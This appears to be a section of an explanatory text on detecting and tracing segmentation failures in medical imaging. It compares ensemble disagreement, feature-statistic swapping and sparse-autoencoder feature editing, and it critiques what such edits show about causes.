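Failures can be detected without knowing what has changed. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that give each predicted mask a confidence score. A hospital can then reject masks that score below a threshold or send them for correction.

The best method in their comparison was to train five networks that differed only in their random starting points, run all five on the same scan, and calculate the Dice score between every pair of masks. The average of the ten scores is the confidence score. The method assumes that the networks will disagree where they are wrong.

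The researchers tested pairwise Dice on images of brain tumours, kidney tumours, the heart, the prostate and COVID-19 lesions, mostly from new scanners, institutions or patient groups. To compare methods, they accepted only the masks whose confidence was above a threshold, calculated the average of 1 − Dice for those masks, and then averaged the results over all thresholds. Pairwise Dice consistently did best. On the kidney and COVID-19 data, it beat a common baseline, a single network's average pixel uncertainty, by more than 0.1.

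Spotting unfamiliar images is a different task from finding bad masks, because every scan from a new hospital may be unfamiliar even when only some of the masks are wrong. One method in the comparison measured how far a scan's features were from those of the training scans. On most datasets it was the best at recognizing images from a new source, but it was not among the best at finding bad masks.

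Pairwise Dice misses mistakes that all the networks share. In one kidney scan, they all marked masses outside the kidneys, so the score did not flag the error. In part of the COVID-19 data, the networks found most lesions but got low Dice scores, which Zenk and colleagues think may reflect a slight annotation shift. The networks' disagreement seemed to capture some of the ambiguity, but a user cannot tell from a low pairwise score whether the image, the patient or the annotator is responsible.

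### Swapping feature statistics

Training several networks takes a lot of compute. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, July 2026) proposes a test that needs only one network. The test alters the activations inside a brain tumour segmenter and measures how much the predicted mask changes.

For each channel at five levels of the encoder, the method replaces the mean and standard deviation with those from a training scan:

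*F*′ = σ′ · (*F* − μ)/σ + μ′

Here *F* is an activation, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel in the new scan, and μ′ and σ′ are those in the training scan. If the new scan has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 6 is one standard deviation above the mean. If the training scan has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the activation becomes 13, which is one standard deviation above the training mean. The decoder then produces a new mask. The software repeats this with four training scans and averages the Dice scores between the new masks and the original. If the average is low, it marks the case for review.

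Le and colleagues used two scan collections, BraTS and UTSW, and counted the worst 20% of masks as failures. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance level. The last column also includes the two settings where the training and test scans came from the same collection.

| Method | Networks | BraTS to UTSW | UTSW to BraTS | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the original prediction | 1 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.836 |
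| Disagreement between networks | 3 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| Swapped statistics | 1 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| Swapped statistics and uncertainty | 1 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.891 |

One network did about as well as three. The researchers chose the combination in the last row using the same data, so they say it still needs independent validation.

The means and standard deviations partly reflect the scanner, but they also contain information about the disease. A simple classifier could predict the BraTS site from them with 49% accuracy, where chance was 17%, and the tumour's grade with 77% accuracy. Swapping them therefore changes more than one candidate cause at a time, so a large change in the mask does not prove that the scanner caused the error. The swap also measures only whether the mask changes, not whether it improves.

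Another experiment makes the scanner explanation less likely. Le and colleagues trained a network to give stable masks when these statistics changed, but its segmentation did not consistently improve. If sensitivity to the statistics had caused most of the errors, reducing it should have helped, unless the extra training did some other harm. The method detects failures, and its designers do not claim that it diagnoses them.

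### Changing features inside the network

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) claim in *Med-SegLens* that they can trace segmentation failures to particular features inside a network and correct them without retraining.

In one study, researchers trained the same type of network separately on brain MRI scans from four groups: adults with glioma, children with glioma, patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa, and healthy people. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a middle layer in each network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original list. A feature often responds to something recognizable, such as edema (swelling around a tumour) in one part of the brain.

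The researchers compared two groups by pairing each feature from one autoencoder with the most similar available feature from the other. They called a pair shared if both its encoder and decoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The adult and child networks shared 58.9% of their features, and the researchers called the rest dataset-specific. They then multiplied selected features by a constant or added one to them, and ran the rest of the network on the altered activations.

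The 70% recovery rate in the paper's summary comes from the 60 worst adult cases. Amplifying the most active features recovered 70.6% of these, compared with 60.0% of the worst cases among children and 63.3% among the sub-Saharan patients. But the adult cases' average Dice score rose only from 25.3% to 43.0%. Even if every unrecovered case had scored zero, the recovered ones would have averaged only about 61%, so many of their masks must still have been poor.

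The rise from 39.4% to 74.2% is for edema only and comes from a different experiment, in which the adult network segmented children's scans.

| Adult network on children's scans | Edema Dice | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.4% | 67.8% |
| Connected-component filtering | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Changing the edema features | 74.2% | 76.9% |

Ahmed and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths for the change and used the true masks to measure the effect of each. A hospital would not have those masks. The researchers suggest choosing the strength from signals such as the network's uncertainty, but they did not report how well that works.

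### Does a repair reveal the cause?

The middle row of the table is a reason for doubt, because it suggests that a repair can work without addressing the cause. Connected-component filtering removes stray regions from the finished mask without using any information about why they appeared, yet it achieved more than half of the improvement in edema Dice.

Before the repair, only 22.2% of the area that the adult network marked as edema was correct. The children may have had less edema than adults, their scanners may have made healthy tissue look swollen, or their annotators may have marked edema more sparingly. Turning down the edema features would raise the score in all three cases.

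The experiment shows that the network's output depends on these features, because the researchers changed them while keeping the weights and the image fixed. The features are therefore an intermediate step in producing the error. But the researchers did not change the scanner, the patients or the annotators, so the experiment does not show which of these differences caused the failure.

Even the claim about where the error arises needs a strict control. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. An earlier method had picked out 16 heads as where the model represents truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads usually did little. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best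 possible edit at each location, the random heads often worked as well as the original 16. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads also worked as well when edited one at a time.

*Med-SegLens* includes a control in which changing random features had little effect on Dice. But it did not search for the best edit to those features, so the control resembles Wang and Veitch's first comparison, which was misleading. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) likewise warns that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary for the behaviour or the best one to edit.

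The label "dataset-specific" is also uncertain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. So some of the 41.1% of features that did not match between the adult and child networks may differ by chance. Ahmed and colleagues could check this by training two autoencoders on the adult network from different random starting points and counting how many features match.

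Chance probably does not explain the strongest effects. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that do not reappear in a new autoencoder have little individual influence, while the stable ones carry most of the useful signal. If the same holds for segmentation networks, a feature that greatly changes the mask is more likely to be stable.

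### From a highlighted area to a tested cause

Grad-CAM and SHAP can help at the start of such an investigation by suggesting what to change. DeGrave and colleagues used maps to notice the laterality marks on COVID-19 radiographs, then swapped the marks between images. For a segmentation failure, the test should also measure how much of the lost Dice score the change restores.

Suppose the lesion segmenter marks false lesions on the second hospital's scans. A radiologist selects those pixels as the target, and the SHAP map highlights a faint bright band that only the second hospital's scanner produces. The band is a candidate cause, which the hospital can check by removing the band from a set of test scans, changing nothing else, and running the network again.

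In the invented example at the start of this section, the new scanner lowered Dice from 0.86 to 0.60 when the first hospital's radiologists drew the masks. If removing the band raises Dice to 0.75 with the same masks, the band accounts for 0.15 of the 0.26 lost. Editing an area of the same size elsewhere in the scans would show whether the improvement comes from removing the band or from editing in general. As a further check, the hospital can add the band to the first hospital's scans, which should lower Dice.

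If removing the band does not change Dice, the band alone did not cause the failure. The map may still have been faithful, since the network can respond to the band without making more mistakes because of it.

The hospital can test the effects of noise and resolution without a map. It can add noise to the first hospital's scans or reduce their resolution, one change at a time, and measure the Dice score after each. It should also have some masks redrawn, whatever the maps highlight.
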